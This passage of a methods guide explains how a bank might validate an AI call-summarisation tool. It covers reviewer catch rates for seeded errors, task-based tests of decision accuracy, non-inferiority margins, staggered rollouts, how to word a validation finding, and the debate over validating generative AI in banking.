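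|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a serious error | 100 | 300 |
| Errors that handlers correct | 100 | 100 |
| Drafts sent unedited | 900 | 900 |
| Unedited drafts with a serious error | 0 | 200 |

A manager can't tell from the 90% acceptance rate alone whether the drafts are good or the handlers aren't reading them closely. Similarly, if the share of edited letters falls from 20% to 10% over a year, the drafts may have improved or the handlers may have stopped reading them closely.

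The study of visit notes that used the vendor's word count shows that editing can be only weakly related to errors. Physicians left 14.9% of 960 AI-drafted notes unedited. When they rated a separate set of 356 notes, they found potentially serious errors in 5.3%. The average share of words that a physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, too wide a range for the drafts alone to explain. The ear, nose and throat specialists gave perfect scores to all 26 notes they rated, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in their notes, compared with 8.3% for family doctors. For these specialists, heavy editing was not a sign of serious errors, though only 21 of their notes had editing data.

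The researchers recommend watching for changes in the number of unedited and heavily edited notes as a sign that physicians have become less vigilant. Such a change is a sensible reason to investigate, but the investigator would still need another way to find out what had changed.

### Physicians who missed errors in drafts

Biro and colleagues tested in 2025 how often reviewers catch errors in drafts. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the experiment, in which 20 primary care physicians each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients in a simulation. Four drafts contained a serious problem:

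- a misspelt drug name
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccines
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 65% of the physicians missed each of the four errors, and only one physician corrected them all. On average, they missed the errors in about two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft without any edits, so at least 20% must have edited the draft and still left the error in. Editing a draft, like sending it unchanged, therefore doesn't prove that the physician checked it carefully.

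Even so, 90% of the physicians said afterwards that they trusted the tool's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use, so the bank would not have detected the problem from a satisfaction survey.

These physicians caught omissions and false statements at about the same rate, between a quarter and a third of the time (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*), even though omissions can be harder to find. There were only four faulty drafts, so this is weak evidence about any particular kind of error.

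The physicians all worked from drafts, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have missed the blood clot if they had written the reply themselves. Some may have missed it because of over-reliance, meaning they accepted the draft when their own judgement would have led to a better answer. Biro and colleagues suggest that the many correct drafts made the physicians less vigilant. If so, a tool that makes fewer errors could leave its users worse at catching the remaining ones.

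The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a similar finding by Dratsch and colleagues, that even experienced radiologists often went along with wrong suggestions. In their experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to 46%.

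Neither experiment involved letters about bank fees, so the bank can't assume that its handlers would do as badly. It has to measure how many errors they catch.

### Adjusting for errors that reviewers miss

Suppose handlers review 300 drafted letters and report no serious errors. If they caught every error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the same calculation as for 300 error-free summaries. But if they catch only a share *s* of errors and the true rate is *p*, the chance that a given draft leads to a reported error is *s* × *p*. The 95% upper limit then comes from

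(1 − *s* × *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = (1 − 0.05^(1/300)) / *s* ≈ 0.01 / *s*.

| Share of errors that handlers catch | Upper limit on the true rate | Faulty drafts in a month of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.0% | 20 |
| Two in three | 1.5% | 30 |
| One in three | 3.0% | 60 |
| One in ten | 9.9% | 199 |

If the handlers catch one error in three, as Biro's physicians roughly did, finding no errors in 300 drafts is compatible with a true error rate of about 3%. At that rate, the bank would send about 40 faulty letters a month even after review. If the handlers find four errors in 300 drafts, or 1.3%, the same correction suggests a true rate of about 4%.

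The bank can estimate *s* with seeded errors. Suppose the validator hides 60 of them among ordinary drafts over several weeks, and the handlers correct 20. The catch rate is 33%, with a 95% interval of about 23% to 46%. The upper limit on the true error rate could therefore be between 2.2% and 4.4%, and a cautious validator would report 4.4%.

Seeded errors also help explain individual handlers' records. Two handlers might each send 95% of their drafts unedited. If one corrects nine out of ten seeded errors and the other corrects only one, the bank can trust the first handler's unedited drafts more than the second's.

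The bank must keep seeded errors from reaching customers, for example by holding the test letters back after the handler presses "send". It should also tell handlers that tests take place, but not when. Handlers who know a batch is a test will probably read it more carefully than usual, which would make the catch rate look too high.

### Making seeded errors realistic

Seeded errors that are easier to spot than real ones also inflate the catch rate, which makes the upper limit too low. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used a language model to insert contradictions into research papers, then asked people to rate 50 of the contradictions. The raters judged that 34% didn't fit coherently with the surrounding sentences. A reader might notice the poor fit before noticing the contradiction.

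Omissions are particularly hard to plant. Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a chosen fact from clinical notes, and 55 of 126 attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact survived elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. The bank would have the same trouble with the late-fee letter. If the validator deleted the sentence about the landlord's $60 but left the total at $95, a handler could find the omission by adding up the amounts. The bank could instead reuse real mistakes that earlier source checks found in the tool's drafts.

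The mix of errors also matters, because automated reviewers are worse at detecting omissions than false or added statements. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI review systems. The best system caught 71, and together they caught 93. The seven errors that they all missed were omissions. Fox and colleagues tested eight designs of automated judge by giving them a flawed note and its correct version. The judges scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time if it contained a false or added statement, but only 50% to 63% of the time if something was missing. Ties counted as half, so guessing would score 50%.

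The validator should therefore measure the catch rate for each kind of error and weight it by how common that kind is in real drafts. Suppose handlers catch 50% of seeded wrong amounts but only 10% of seeded omissions. If the validator plants equal numbers of both, the overall catch rate is 30%, and finding no errors in 300 drafts puts an upper limit of 3.3% on the error rate. If source checks show that three-quarters of the tool's real errors are omissions and the rest are wrong amounts, the weighted catch rate is 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%, and the limit rises to 5%.

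## Testing whether people decide as well with the output

Seeded errors show how many of a tool's mistakes handlers miss, but not whether they would have decided better without the tool. To find out, the validator can run a task-based test. People answer questions or make decisions with and without the output, and someone scores the results against an answer key.

For the complaint-call tool, suppose the validator picks 60 old calls. Experienced staff listen to each one without a time limit and agree on what the bank's policy entitles the customer to. Their decisions become the answer key. Twenty handlers who know nothing about these complaints then decide all 60. Software randomly picks 30 calls for each handler to decide from the summary, and the handler decides the other 30 from the recording. Each call gets about ten decisions from the summary and ten from the recording, and no handler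 decides the same call twice.

Because chance alone determines which calls a handler decides from the summary, the two sets of decisions should, on average, be alike in every other way. The difference in average loss therefore estimates the average Δ, the loss that the summary causes. If offers miss the right amount by $14 on average with summaries and by $11 with recordings, the summaries add about $3 of error per complaint.

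An average of $3 could mean that every offer is $3 further off or that one in twenty is $60 further off, so the validator should also compare the offers call by call. If nine of ten handlers offer $35 for the late-fee call after reading the summary, and eight of ten offer $95 after hearing the recording, the summary very likely caused the difference. But the experiment can't show what any one of those nine would have offered after hearing the recording.

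The handlers in this test would spend 220 hours listening to calls. If handlers without a summary would normally work from the call taker's note, the note is a better comparison than the call and much quicker to read.

Automatic measures of the text are cheaper but are a poor substitute for testing people's decisions. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), clinicians made different treatment decisions when they read a language model's summaries instead of the originals, although the summaries did well on standard quality measures. Two scores for how closely a summary matched the original correlated only weakly (0.17 and 0.15) with whether clinicians advised patients to manage the problem themselves.

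### SUMMAC, the 1998 evaluation

Researchers call a task-based test an extrinsic evaluation, as opposed to an intrinsic evaluation, which judges the text itself. *Multi-document Summarization by Graph Search and Matching* reports an early extrinsic evaluation in which people made 1,200 decisions about whether a document was relevant to a query. They decided faster from summaries than from full texts, without a significant loss of accuracy.

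The US government completed a much larger evaluation, SUMMAC, in May 1998. *The TIPSTER SUMMAC Text Summarization Evaluation* (Mani, House and colleagues, 1999) describes it as the first large evaluation that was independent of the developers. Sixteen systems took part, most of which copied passages from newspaper articles. The readers were 51 professional information analysts. In the main task, an analyst read a topic description and either a full document or a summary, without being told which, then decided whether the document was relevant to the topic. These decisions were scored against earlier judgements of the full texts.

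| What the analyst read | Average time | Relevant documents found | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 59 seconds | 59% | 0.67 |
| Summary of any length | 33 seconds | 56% | 0.64 |
| Summary at 10% of the full length | 20 seconds | 44% | 0.53 |
| First 10% of the article | 23 seconds | 31% | 0.42 |

The F-score combines the share of relevant documents that analysts found with the share of their "relevant" verdicts that were right. Accuracy fell with summaries mainly because analysts missed more relevant documents. They wrongly accepted irrelevant ones about as often as they did with full texts. If the bank's tool mainly errs by omission, handlers will probably overlook losses more often than they invent them.

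Even with the full text, analysts missed about four in ten relevant documents, partly because people disagreed about what was relevant. When 14 analysts judged the same full texts, any two agreed on 69.1% of them, and all 14 agreed on only 16.6%. A low score against the key could therefore reflect a difference of opinion rather than a bad summary.

*Automatic text summarization* (2019) describes a later method that avoids this problem by comparing a reader's decision from the summary with the same reader's decision from the full text. Disagreement between people no longer matters, but each reader has to decide twice. The method therefore relies on Holland's two assumptions, which fail if a handler remembers the complaint from the first decision.

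Researchers have kept using task-based tests for newer systems. *Is Summary Useful or Not?* (2023), for example, describes a collection of 400 source texts, 400 human summaries and 3,200 summaries from eight systems, built to compare how useful they were in other tasks.

### Eight physicians and eight heart failure patients

Readers can also answer questions instead of making a decision. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) tested record summaries for patients admitted to hospital with heart failure. GPT-4o picked out facts from each patient's recent notes and combined them into a summary that cited the notes.

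Eight physicians each reviewed the same eight patients. For half the patients they had only the hospital's record system, and for the other half they had the summary as well. They answered 19 questions about each patient, such as whether the patient had had a heart ultrasound in the last six months. Two members of the research team had prepared the answer key by reading the records without a time limit.

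| Assigned condition | Record and summary | Record alone | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per patient | 9.45 minutes | 10.30 minutes | 0.46 |
| Correct answers | 86.7% | 88.1% | 0.42 |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Physicians varied in how much time the summary saved them, and some benefited substantially.

Practice affected physicians' speed more than the summary did. They averaged 12.50 minutes on their first patient and 8.57 on their last. If they had all worked from the record alone first and received the summaries later, the summaries would have appeared to save several minutes. The researchers avoided this by alternating the two conditions and varying the order of the patients.

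All eight physicians nevertheless said they were likely or very likely to use the summaries in practice, and seven expected to save time. Verma and colleagues suggest that the test underestimated the benefit, because physicians in a hospital return to a record several times, often after interruptions, and have to remember what to look for. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

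People also tend to overestimate the time they save, as the Stanford physicians did. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study of software that drafts notes from conversations with patients, most users reported saving hours a week. System logs showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day, though the logs and the survey covered slightly different work.

Physicians with the whole record answered 88.1% of questions correctly, so they still got about one in eight wrong. Without this comparison, a validator would have seen only the 86.7% accuracy of physicians using the summary and might have blamed the tool for every mistake.

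### Assigned use and chosen use

Accuracy was slightly lower with summaries when compared by assigned condition, which is the only fair test. The study's abstract gives different figures, 88.0% with summaries and 86.4% without, which seem to favour the summaries. Both differences are small enough to be chance.

According to the abstract, physicians who had a summary said they relied on it alone for 69.5% of questions and used the record for the rest. That share was 82.7% for questions about past heart procedures, but only 27.6% for questions about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a type of heart drug. It is easier to confirm that a summary mentions something than to trust that an omission means the record contains nothing on the subject.

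Simple arithmetic suggests that the questions they took to the record were harder. If the 69.5% of answers that came from the summary were 88.0% correct, and the condition's overall accuracy was 86.7%, the other answers must have been about 84% correct:

0.695 × 88.0% + 0.305 × 84% ≈ 86.7%.

Consulting the record probably didn't make these answers worse. Physicians are more likely to have consulted it when the answer was hard to find or the summary looked wrong.

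At the bank, the same thing could make a harmful tool look good. In this invented example, 70% of complaints are simple and 30% are difficult, and one group of handlers can choose between the summary and the recording.

| | Handlers with the recording only | Handlers with both |
|---|---|---|
| Simple complaints decided correctly | 95% | 93%, using the summary |
| Difficult complaints decided correctly | 70% | 70%, using the recording |
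| All complaints decided correctly | 87.5% | 86.1% |

Access to the summary lowers accuracy by 1.4 points. But among handlers who had both the summary and the recording, 93% of decisions made from the summary were right, compared with 70% of those made from the recording.

Verma and colleagues found that physicians who used the summary more finished faster (P = 0.002), but this finding has this weakness too. One physician found that a summary's facts were "completely wrong", and another mostly stopped using a summary because many of its fields were blank. A bad summary could cause both low use and a slow review, so the finding doesn't show that physicians who used their summaries less would have saved time by using them more.

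A validator can still study a tool that people use only some of the time. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 238 physicians to receive DAX, Nabla or no note-writing tool. Physicians used DAX in only 33.5% of visits and Nabla in only 29.5%. The researchers compared everyone in each group, however often they used the tool (an intention-to-treat analysis). Time spent on notes fell by 9.5% in the Nabla group compared with the group without a tool (95% interval 1.8% to 17.2%). The DAX group showed no significant change.

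The 9.5% is the effect of offering Nabla to physicians. If the tool made no difference to visits where physicians didn't use it, the saving where they did was roughly 9.5/29.5 ≈ 32%, with an interval of about 6% to 58%. This estimate still relies on the random assignment, so it doesn't assume that the visits where physicians chose to use the tool resembled the others.

### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

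The assigned comparison in Verma and colleagues' study doesn't show that physicians are as accurate with the summaries. Each condition had only about 30 questionnaires. The published averages and standard deviations give a 95% interval for the difference that runs from about 5 points worse with the summaries to 3 points better. If the bank's handlers were 5 points less accurate with summaries, they would get 100 more complaints wrong every month.

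SUMMAC couldn't rule out a loss of accuracy either. In a second task, analysts sorted documents into categories, and their F-score fell from 0.50 with full texts to 0.43 with short summaries. The drop was not statistically significant, because the study could only detect differences of about 0.09 or more. NIST's *TIPSTER Text Summarization Evaluation Conference* (2000) describes decisions from summaries as "almost as accurate as with full-text", although the F-score with short summaries was 14% lower.

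*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) similarly concludes that the two kinds of summary are of "comparable quality". Reviewers rated the model's summaries 3.67 out of 5 and the physicians' 3.77 (P = 0.21). The P-value doesn't show that reviewers also found more errors in the model's summaries, an average of 2.91 each compared with 1.82 in the physicians'.

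A non-inferiority test of accuracy would have to rule out a loss as large as the bank's margin. For two equal groups of independent answers, the number needed in each is

n ≈ 2p(1 − p)(z₁ + z₂)² / M².

Here *p* is the expected accuracy and M is the margin. Setting z₁ to 1.645 allows a 5% risk of passing a tool that is worse by exactly the margin, and z₂ is again 0.84 for 80% power. With 87% accuracy and a margin of 3 points,

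n ≈ 2 × 0.87 × 0.13 × (1.645 + 0.84)² / 0.03² ≈ 1,550.

If the bank wants the lower end of a 95% interval to clear the margin, it has to set z₁ to 1.96, which raises the number to about 1,970.

Answers about the same case may not be independent, because one confusing record can cause several mistakes. If each case has 19 questions and any two answers about it have a correlation of 0.05, the validator needs 1 + 18 × 0.05 = 1.9 times as many answers as if they were independent.

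| Margin | Extra wrong decisions a month at the bank | Independent answers per condition | With a correlation of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 100 | 560 | 1,060 |
| 3 points | 60 | 1,550 | 2,950 |
| 1 point | 20 | 14,000 | 26,600 |

For a 3-point margin, 2,950 answers would mean about 155 questionnaires in each condition, five times as many as Verma and colleagues had. The correlation in their study may have been lower than 0.05, since the scores varied between questionnaires about as much as they would if the answers were independent. But the test needs more answers if the tool is slightly worse. If summaries really lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, the validator would need about 5,500 independent answers per condition for an 80% chance of showing that the loss is under 3 points.

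Ignoring the correlation between documents written by the same doctor can change a study's conclusion. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, randomly assigned eye doctors in Kyoto to edit a model's drafts or write from scratch. Seventeen doctors each wrote a discharge summary and a referral letter for six simulated patients. Those with drafts took 59 seconds less on discharge summaries (P = 0.18) and 53 seconds more on referral letters (P = 0.08). When the researchers reanalyzed the data as if every document came from a different doctor, the P-values fell to 0.047 and 0.002, and both differences would have counted as significant.

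### Choosing a margin

With a 3-point margin, the bank would accept a tool that causes almost 60 more wrong decisions a month. It might tolerate that if the mistakes cost $5 each, but not if they meant rejecting valid complaints.

Gao, Balu and colleagues explain their margin unusually clearly in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*. Scout is a tool at Duke Health that searches patient records and writes answers with citations. Twenty staff in seven specialties each completed ten cases, five with Scout and five without, in random order. Senior physicians then scored the results from 0 to 10 without knowing which involved Scout. On the accuracy scale, 8 meant no clinically significant errors and 7 meant an error of moderate importance. The researchers set the margin at 0.5, half the distance between adjacent scores, and the physicians agreed that nobody would notice a smaller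 difference in practice.

Scout reduced the average time from 9.67 minutes to 6.03. It passed on accuracy, completeness and relevance, with an average difference in accuracy of 0.20 points in its favour (95% interval −0.20 to 0.61). Staff thought they did slightly worse with Scout, but the physicians who scored their work did not find this.

If Scout had made one output in 40 worse by 8 points and left the rest unchanged, the average would have fallen by 0.2, which is within the interval. The bank should therefore set a separate limit for serious errors, such as offers wrong by $50 or more.

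A tool can pass a non-inferiority test and still be worse by a statistically significant amount. If a very large test gave a confidence interval of 0.2 to 1.8 points for the loss of accuracy, the tool would pass with a 3-point margin even though it clearly causes some mistakes. The validator should report the interval as well as whether the tool passed.

### What recent trials measure

Hospitals and universities have run or registered several randomised trials of AI summaries and drafts since 2025. Comparable trials in law or government are hard to find. Even in medicine, the main outcome measured is usually time, opinions or the quality of the text.

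*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a 2,069-patient trial of a chatbot that interviewed patients and wrote a report for the specialist they were about to see. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used the chatbot on their own and 4.41 minutes without it. With the chatbot, specialists also rated coordination of care higher, and patients found communication easier. The shorter consultations may have been more efficient, but the specialists may also have asked too few questions, and none of these measures would distinguish the two.

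*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* also measured time. Physicians took 43% as long to write notes with the model's help, and the notes were modestly better. Takayama and colleagues used time as their main end point too, with experts' ratings of the documents as a secondary one.

Other trials rely on people's own ratings. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* describes a 90-day trial with 284 clinicians, who either receive summaries of patients' charts or work as usual. The main outcome is how demanding the clinicians say their work is. In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, readers rated how informative, readable and detailed the texts were. The margin was 1 point on a scale from 1 to 10.

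Kumar and colleagues tested understanding directly, in a study described by 2 Minute Medicine. Each participant read two hospital discharge notes in their original form and two that GPT-4 had put into plain language, then answered multiple-choice questions. Participants scored 1.2 points higher with the plain versions. Only 553 of the 1,039 people who enrolled finished, and those who dropped out were disproportionately Black or without a bachelor's degree. Everyone who finished had read both kinds of note, so the comparison is still fair, but the dropouts make it less certain that the result holds for everyone.

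*The Accuracy and Efficacy of Large Language Model Written Hospital Course Summaries*, a planned trial from Pavol Jozef Safarik University, will check the text itself. Physicians will edit a model's draft for some of 786 hospital discharges and write the summaries for the rest themselves. A committee that doesn't know which summaries started as a model's draft will check whether each one has all the important information and nothing false. The margin is 5 percentage points. NYU Langone, whose earlier study found more invented content in the model's drafts, also plans to turn its tool on for only some clinicians. It will compare the quality of the two groups' notes and the time they take to write, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*.

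None of these trials took as its main end point whether readers later made the right decision. A bank could cite them as evidence that drafts sometimes save time, but it would still have to test whether its own handlers make the right offers.

### Staggered rollout

A bank that has already decided to introduce a tool may not want to withhold it from half its staff for a year. It can instead give the tool to one team after another in random order and compare the teams that have it with those still waiting. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge design.

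Suppose reviewers check a sample of offers against the recordings every month. After the first teams get the tool, their share of wrong offers falls from 12% to 9%. A before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole drop of 3 percentage points to the tool. But if the share also fell from 12% to 10% in the teams still waiting for the tool, perhaps because the bank had clarified its policy, the tool's effect is only about 1 point.

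Afshar and Baumann (2026) present a trial of this kind from the University of Wisconsin in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, which tested a tool that drafts notes from conversations with patients. Rethinking Clinical Trials reports that it randomised 66 clinicians individually rather than by clinic and ran for 24 weeks. The clinicians' score for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points (95% interval 0.25 to 0.62), according to *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*. *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, from Consultant360, reports that they spent about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) less a day on documentation, without a loss of note quality.

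Randomising individuals rather than teams helps because there are usually few teams, and people in the same team tend to make the same mistakes. If reviewers check 100 offers from each team, a correlation of only 0.01 between offers from the same team halves the information they provide. But handlers who sit together may share summaries with colleagues who don't have the tool yet, which would make its effect look smaller.

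### Deciding the same complaint twice

If everyone already has the tool, the bank can have two handlers decide the same new complaint independently, one from the summary and one from the recording. The bank should choose at random which handler gets the recording. A reviewer then settles any disagreement before the bank replies, so no customer loses money because of the test.

Two handlers can disagree even when they have the same information, so the bank needs pairs in which both use the recording, as well as mixed pairs in which one uses the recording and the other uses the summary. If offers differ by $50 or more in 14% of the mixed pairs and 10% of the recording-only pairs, the summaries may account for the extra 4 points. The bank would need about 1,000 pairs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size.

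Few banks would pay for that much listening, but even 100 mixed pairs could be worth the 37 hours needed to play the recordings. The reviewer can read each summary that led to a different offer and find out what it left out or got wrong. Disagreements can also reveal summaries that are accurate but misleading, which would pass a source check.

### Artificial tasks, learning and rare harms

Handlers in an experiment know that someone will score their decisions, and they have no queue of customers waiting. The validator can make the test more realistic by giving handlers their normal working hours and number of complaints.

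The questions can also hint at what to look for. If a test asks whether the customer had any further losses, a handler may search for the landlord's charge when she otherwise wouldn't have thought of it. It is safer to ask only for an offer and the reasons for it. Taking part can have a similar effect, since a handler who has just heard several recordings may be quicker to notice what a summary lacks. Gao and colleagues checked whether Scout's effect depended on which half of the test came first and found no evidence that it did, but the bank would have to check this for its own handlers.

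A short test also can't show how people's use of a tool will change. Handlers may learn which parts of a summary to distrust, or they may stop checking summaries if they notice no mistakes for months. The bank could repeat the test with new calls after six months, using both experienced users and recent recruits.

Real-world outcomes are even harder to test than decisions. An epocrates report describes a trial of an AI tool in 16 Kenyan clinics, with 9,691 patients. The tool warned clinicians about possible mistakes rather than writing summaries. Reviewers did not know which clinicians had the tool, and they rated the diagnoses and treatment plans made with it as better. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. Reliably detecting a difference that small would have required about 80,000 patients in each group, and more if patients at the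 same clinic had similar outcomes.

The worst mistakes at the bank may be rarer still. Suppose once in 5,000 complaints, a summary leads a handler to reject a valid claim from someone about to lose her home. This would happen about five times a year, but a test with 60 randomly chosen complaints would have only about a 1% chance of including such a case. The validator has to add some of these cases deliberately and report their results separately.

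## Writing the validation finding and keeping it current

A validator will usually have mixed results after source checks, a preference study and a decision test. The validation finding turns these results into a decision about what the bank may use the tool for. Many readers of the finding will never see the test results, so it has to make clear how much each result supports.

### Setting thresholds before the tests

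Managers should decide how much error the bank can accept before anyone sees a result. Suppose they will accept a serious error, one that could change an offer by $50 or more, in up to 2% of summaries of ordinary calls. The validator plans to check 600 summaries and to pass the tool only if the 95% upper limit on the error rate is below 2%. That allows six serious errors at most. The validator can calculate in advance how often tools of different quality would pass:

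| True rate of serious errors | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 97% |
| 1% | 61% |
| 2% | 4% |

A tool with half the permitted error rate would therefore fail about four times in ten. If the managers would regret losing such a tool, they should pay for a larger sample now, because asking for one after a failure would look like an excuse.

They also need a rule for inconclusive results, because people who want the tool will otherwise be tempted to treat them as passes. Suppose the bank will tolerate handlers losing up to 3 percentage points of accuracy when they decide from summaries. It could approve the tool if the whole 95% interval for the loss is below 3 points, refuse it if the whole interval is above 3 points, and otherwise allow restricted use for six months.

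### A finding for the complaint-call tool

Here is a short finding for the bank's tool. All its numbers are invented.

> Handlers may use version 3.2 of the summariser until 30 June 2027 to decide compensation of up to $1,000 on English-language calls with one complaint and a clear line. For all other calls, and before rejecting any complaint, they must play the recording. The evidence supports the claim that summaries are faithful to the call, but only for ordinary calls. Reviewers checked 600 random summaries of ordinary calls against the recordings and found 5 with a serious error, so the true rate could be as high as 1.7% (limit: 2%). They found 6 in 150 summaries of difficult calls, where the rate could be as high as 7.7% (limit: 5%). Both figures assume that the reviewers missed nothing. The evidence also supports the claims that handlers prefer summaries to call takers' notes and that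 reviewers find the summaries acceptable. Handlers preferred the summary in 230 comparisons and the note in 130, with 40 ties, though we set no threshold for this. Two reviewers with the recordings both accepted 564 of the 600 summaries of ordinary calls (minimum: 540), disagreed about 24 and both rejected 12. We have not established that handlers decide as well from summaries as from the full call. They made the right offer in 516 of 600 decisions from summaries and 525 of 600 from recordings, so summaries could lower accuracy by as much as 5.3 points (limit: 3). We did not test whether end results are any worse for customers or the bank. We also did not test calls in Spanish, handlers with under three months' experience, or use of the summaries in letters to customers.

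The tool failed the source check on difficult calls, so handlers can't rely on it for those calls. The decision test was inconclusive, so the approval is temporary, and handlers have to check the cases where a mistake could leave a customer with nothing. If about 200 calls a month are difficult and handlers would reject another 270 complaints, they will have to play about 470 recordings a month. That takes 172 hours, compared with 733 for all 2,000 calls.

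From the same results, someone keen to launch the tool might write the five sentences below.

| Badly worded finding | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "The summariser is 99% accurate." | The figure is the share of ordinary calls without a serious error. It ignores minor errors, difficult calls and the margin of error. |
| "It outperforms our staff." | Handlers preferred its summaries to notes that staff wrote while other callers waited. Nobody compared the accuracy of the two. |
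| "Handlers decide equally well with it." | The difference was not statistically significant, but the test could not rule out a loss of 5 points. |
| "Handlers will catch any remaining errors." | Nobody measured how many they catch, and most of them will not hear the call. |
| "The tool is validated for complaint handling." | This gives no version, type of call or end date, so it would seem to cover Spanish calls and next year's model. |

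Each sentence starts from a real result, which makes the exaggeration hard to notice for a reader who has only the finding.

### Tests that banks' validators propose

Bhattacharyya and colleagues at Wells Fargo list five groups of tests under outcomes analysis. One covers the quality and reproducibility of the output, and another covers offensive language. The other three add to the checks in the finding above.

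In a robustness test, the validator changes the input in ways that shouldn't matter, such as by swapping in synonyms or adding misspellings, and checks whether the summary keeps its meaning. In weakness detection, software groups similar inputs so that the validator can look for groups with unusually poor results. This could reveal a kind of difficult call that nobody had thought to define.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest several automated methods for detecting hallucinations. In one, the model answers the same request several times, and inconsistency between the versions is a warning sign. This can expose an invented detail that appears in only one version, but it won't catch the missing $60 from the landlord if the model leaves it out every time. They say that people should always check a sample to find out how often an automated score is wrong.

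They also recommend comparing the tool with a simpler one, such as software that copies important sentences from the transcript. If the simpler tool did as well, the bank would have no reason to accept the risk of invented content.

*Managing the Model Risks of Generative AI Productivity Tools in Banking*, an abstract by Gonis, Kalantzaki and colleagues at the British bank Virgin Money and the consultancy PwC, describes a validation of tools that draft text, summarise documents and email threads, and answer questions about documents. The team evaluated over a thousand outputs for accuracy, coverage, bias, toxicity, privacy, relevance, redundancy, robustness, and style and tone. Language models generated test material and scored the results, which subject experts also reviewed.

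A thousand outputs may still be few for a tool with many uses. If the team had divided them equally among ten tasks, a task with a perfect score could still have an error rate of about 3%. Artificial test documents may also be tidier than real ones. A validator could use them to find weaknesses with little effort, then estimate the error rate from real calls.

Both proposals mainly test the text. They can support the claim that a summary is faithful to its source, but a bank that adopted either would still need a separate test of whether handlers make the right offers.

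### Whether generative tools should be validated at all

Risk.net's *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* (2026) reports that most banks classed Microsoft Copilot and similar applications as productivity tools rather than models, which let them skip validation even before SR 26-2 left generative AI out of the US guidance. But at least two large banks, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, validated such tools by default.

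The head of AI at a large global bank told Risk.net, "You cannot validate a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model like the one behind Copilot. This view is reasonable because suppliers reveal little about how they built these models, the same question can produce different answers, and employees use Copilot for more tasks than anyone could test. Validation also delays tools that competitors may already have.

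Some British firms have similar doubts. At roundtables held by the Bank of England (2026), several participants said their traditional approach to validation would not be sustainable as generative AI spread. That approach emphasises how a model turns inputs into outputs, which is hard to establish for a complex AI model.

Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, takes the opposite view and recommends that banks classify both the generative system and each application built on it as models, and validate them before use. He accepts that foundation models are hard to validate in the traditional sense, but wants banks to manage risks such as hallucination through the same process as other model risks.

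Sharma's *A global governance framework for generative artificial intelligence in financial risk management* reports a pilot on 100 excerpts from public documents. The hallucination rate fell from 14.2% to 3.1% under the framework. This is evidence that a package of controls can help, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from validation. The pilot used one fixed version of GPT-4 from 2023, so it also can't show how well the controls work when a supplier changes the model.

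The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Nobody can show that a general-purpose model is fit for every use, but the complaint-call tool has one use, one set of instructions and a recording to check each summary against. A validator can measure the tool's error rate without understanding how the underlying model works, just as they can count defaults without knowing why each borrower stopped paying.

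The objection is much stronger for Copilot as a whole. A source check of 600 calls takes 220 hours of listening, and no bank could do a similar check for every way its employees use an assistant. It has to choose which uses to check this closely based on the consequences of failure, and the OCC also suggests considering how much authority the tool has and how closely people oversee it. A tool that tidies up meeting notes might need only basic controls, but one that staff rely on to decide what customers are paid should get a proper validation, whatever the bank calls it.

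The label still matters because it may determine whether anyone independent tests the tool and has the authority to stop its use. Regulators may settle the question. Risk.net expects separate US guidance eventually, and notes that supervisors based SR 11-7 on practices banks had already developed. India's central bank has proposed including generative AI in its model risk rules, according to Chartis' *The RBI's Enterprise-wide MRM Principles*.

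### When human review can justify approval

Banks often rely on human review to make up for what validation can't establish. Sharma calls it "the single most important control" for risks such as hallucination. In Bhattacharyya and colleagues' version, certified subject-matter experts always review an output before anyone uses it for a decision.

Breeden (2025), in *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, calls reliance on this control one of the "great fallacies" in current discussions, for three reasons. People who monitor a system that rarely fails become less attentive over time. They miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, as studies of airport screeners and inspectors of nuclear weapons parts have found. They also come to trust a system that is usually right. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that some bank leaders have begun to worry about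 the same problem.

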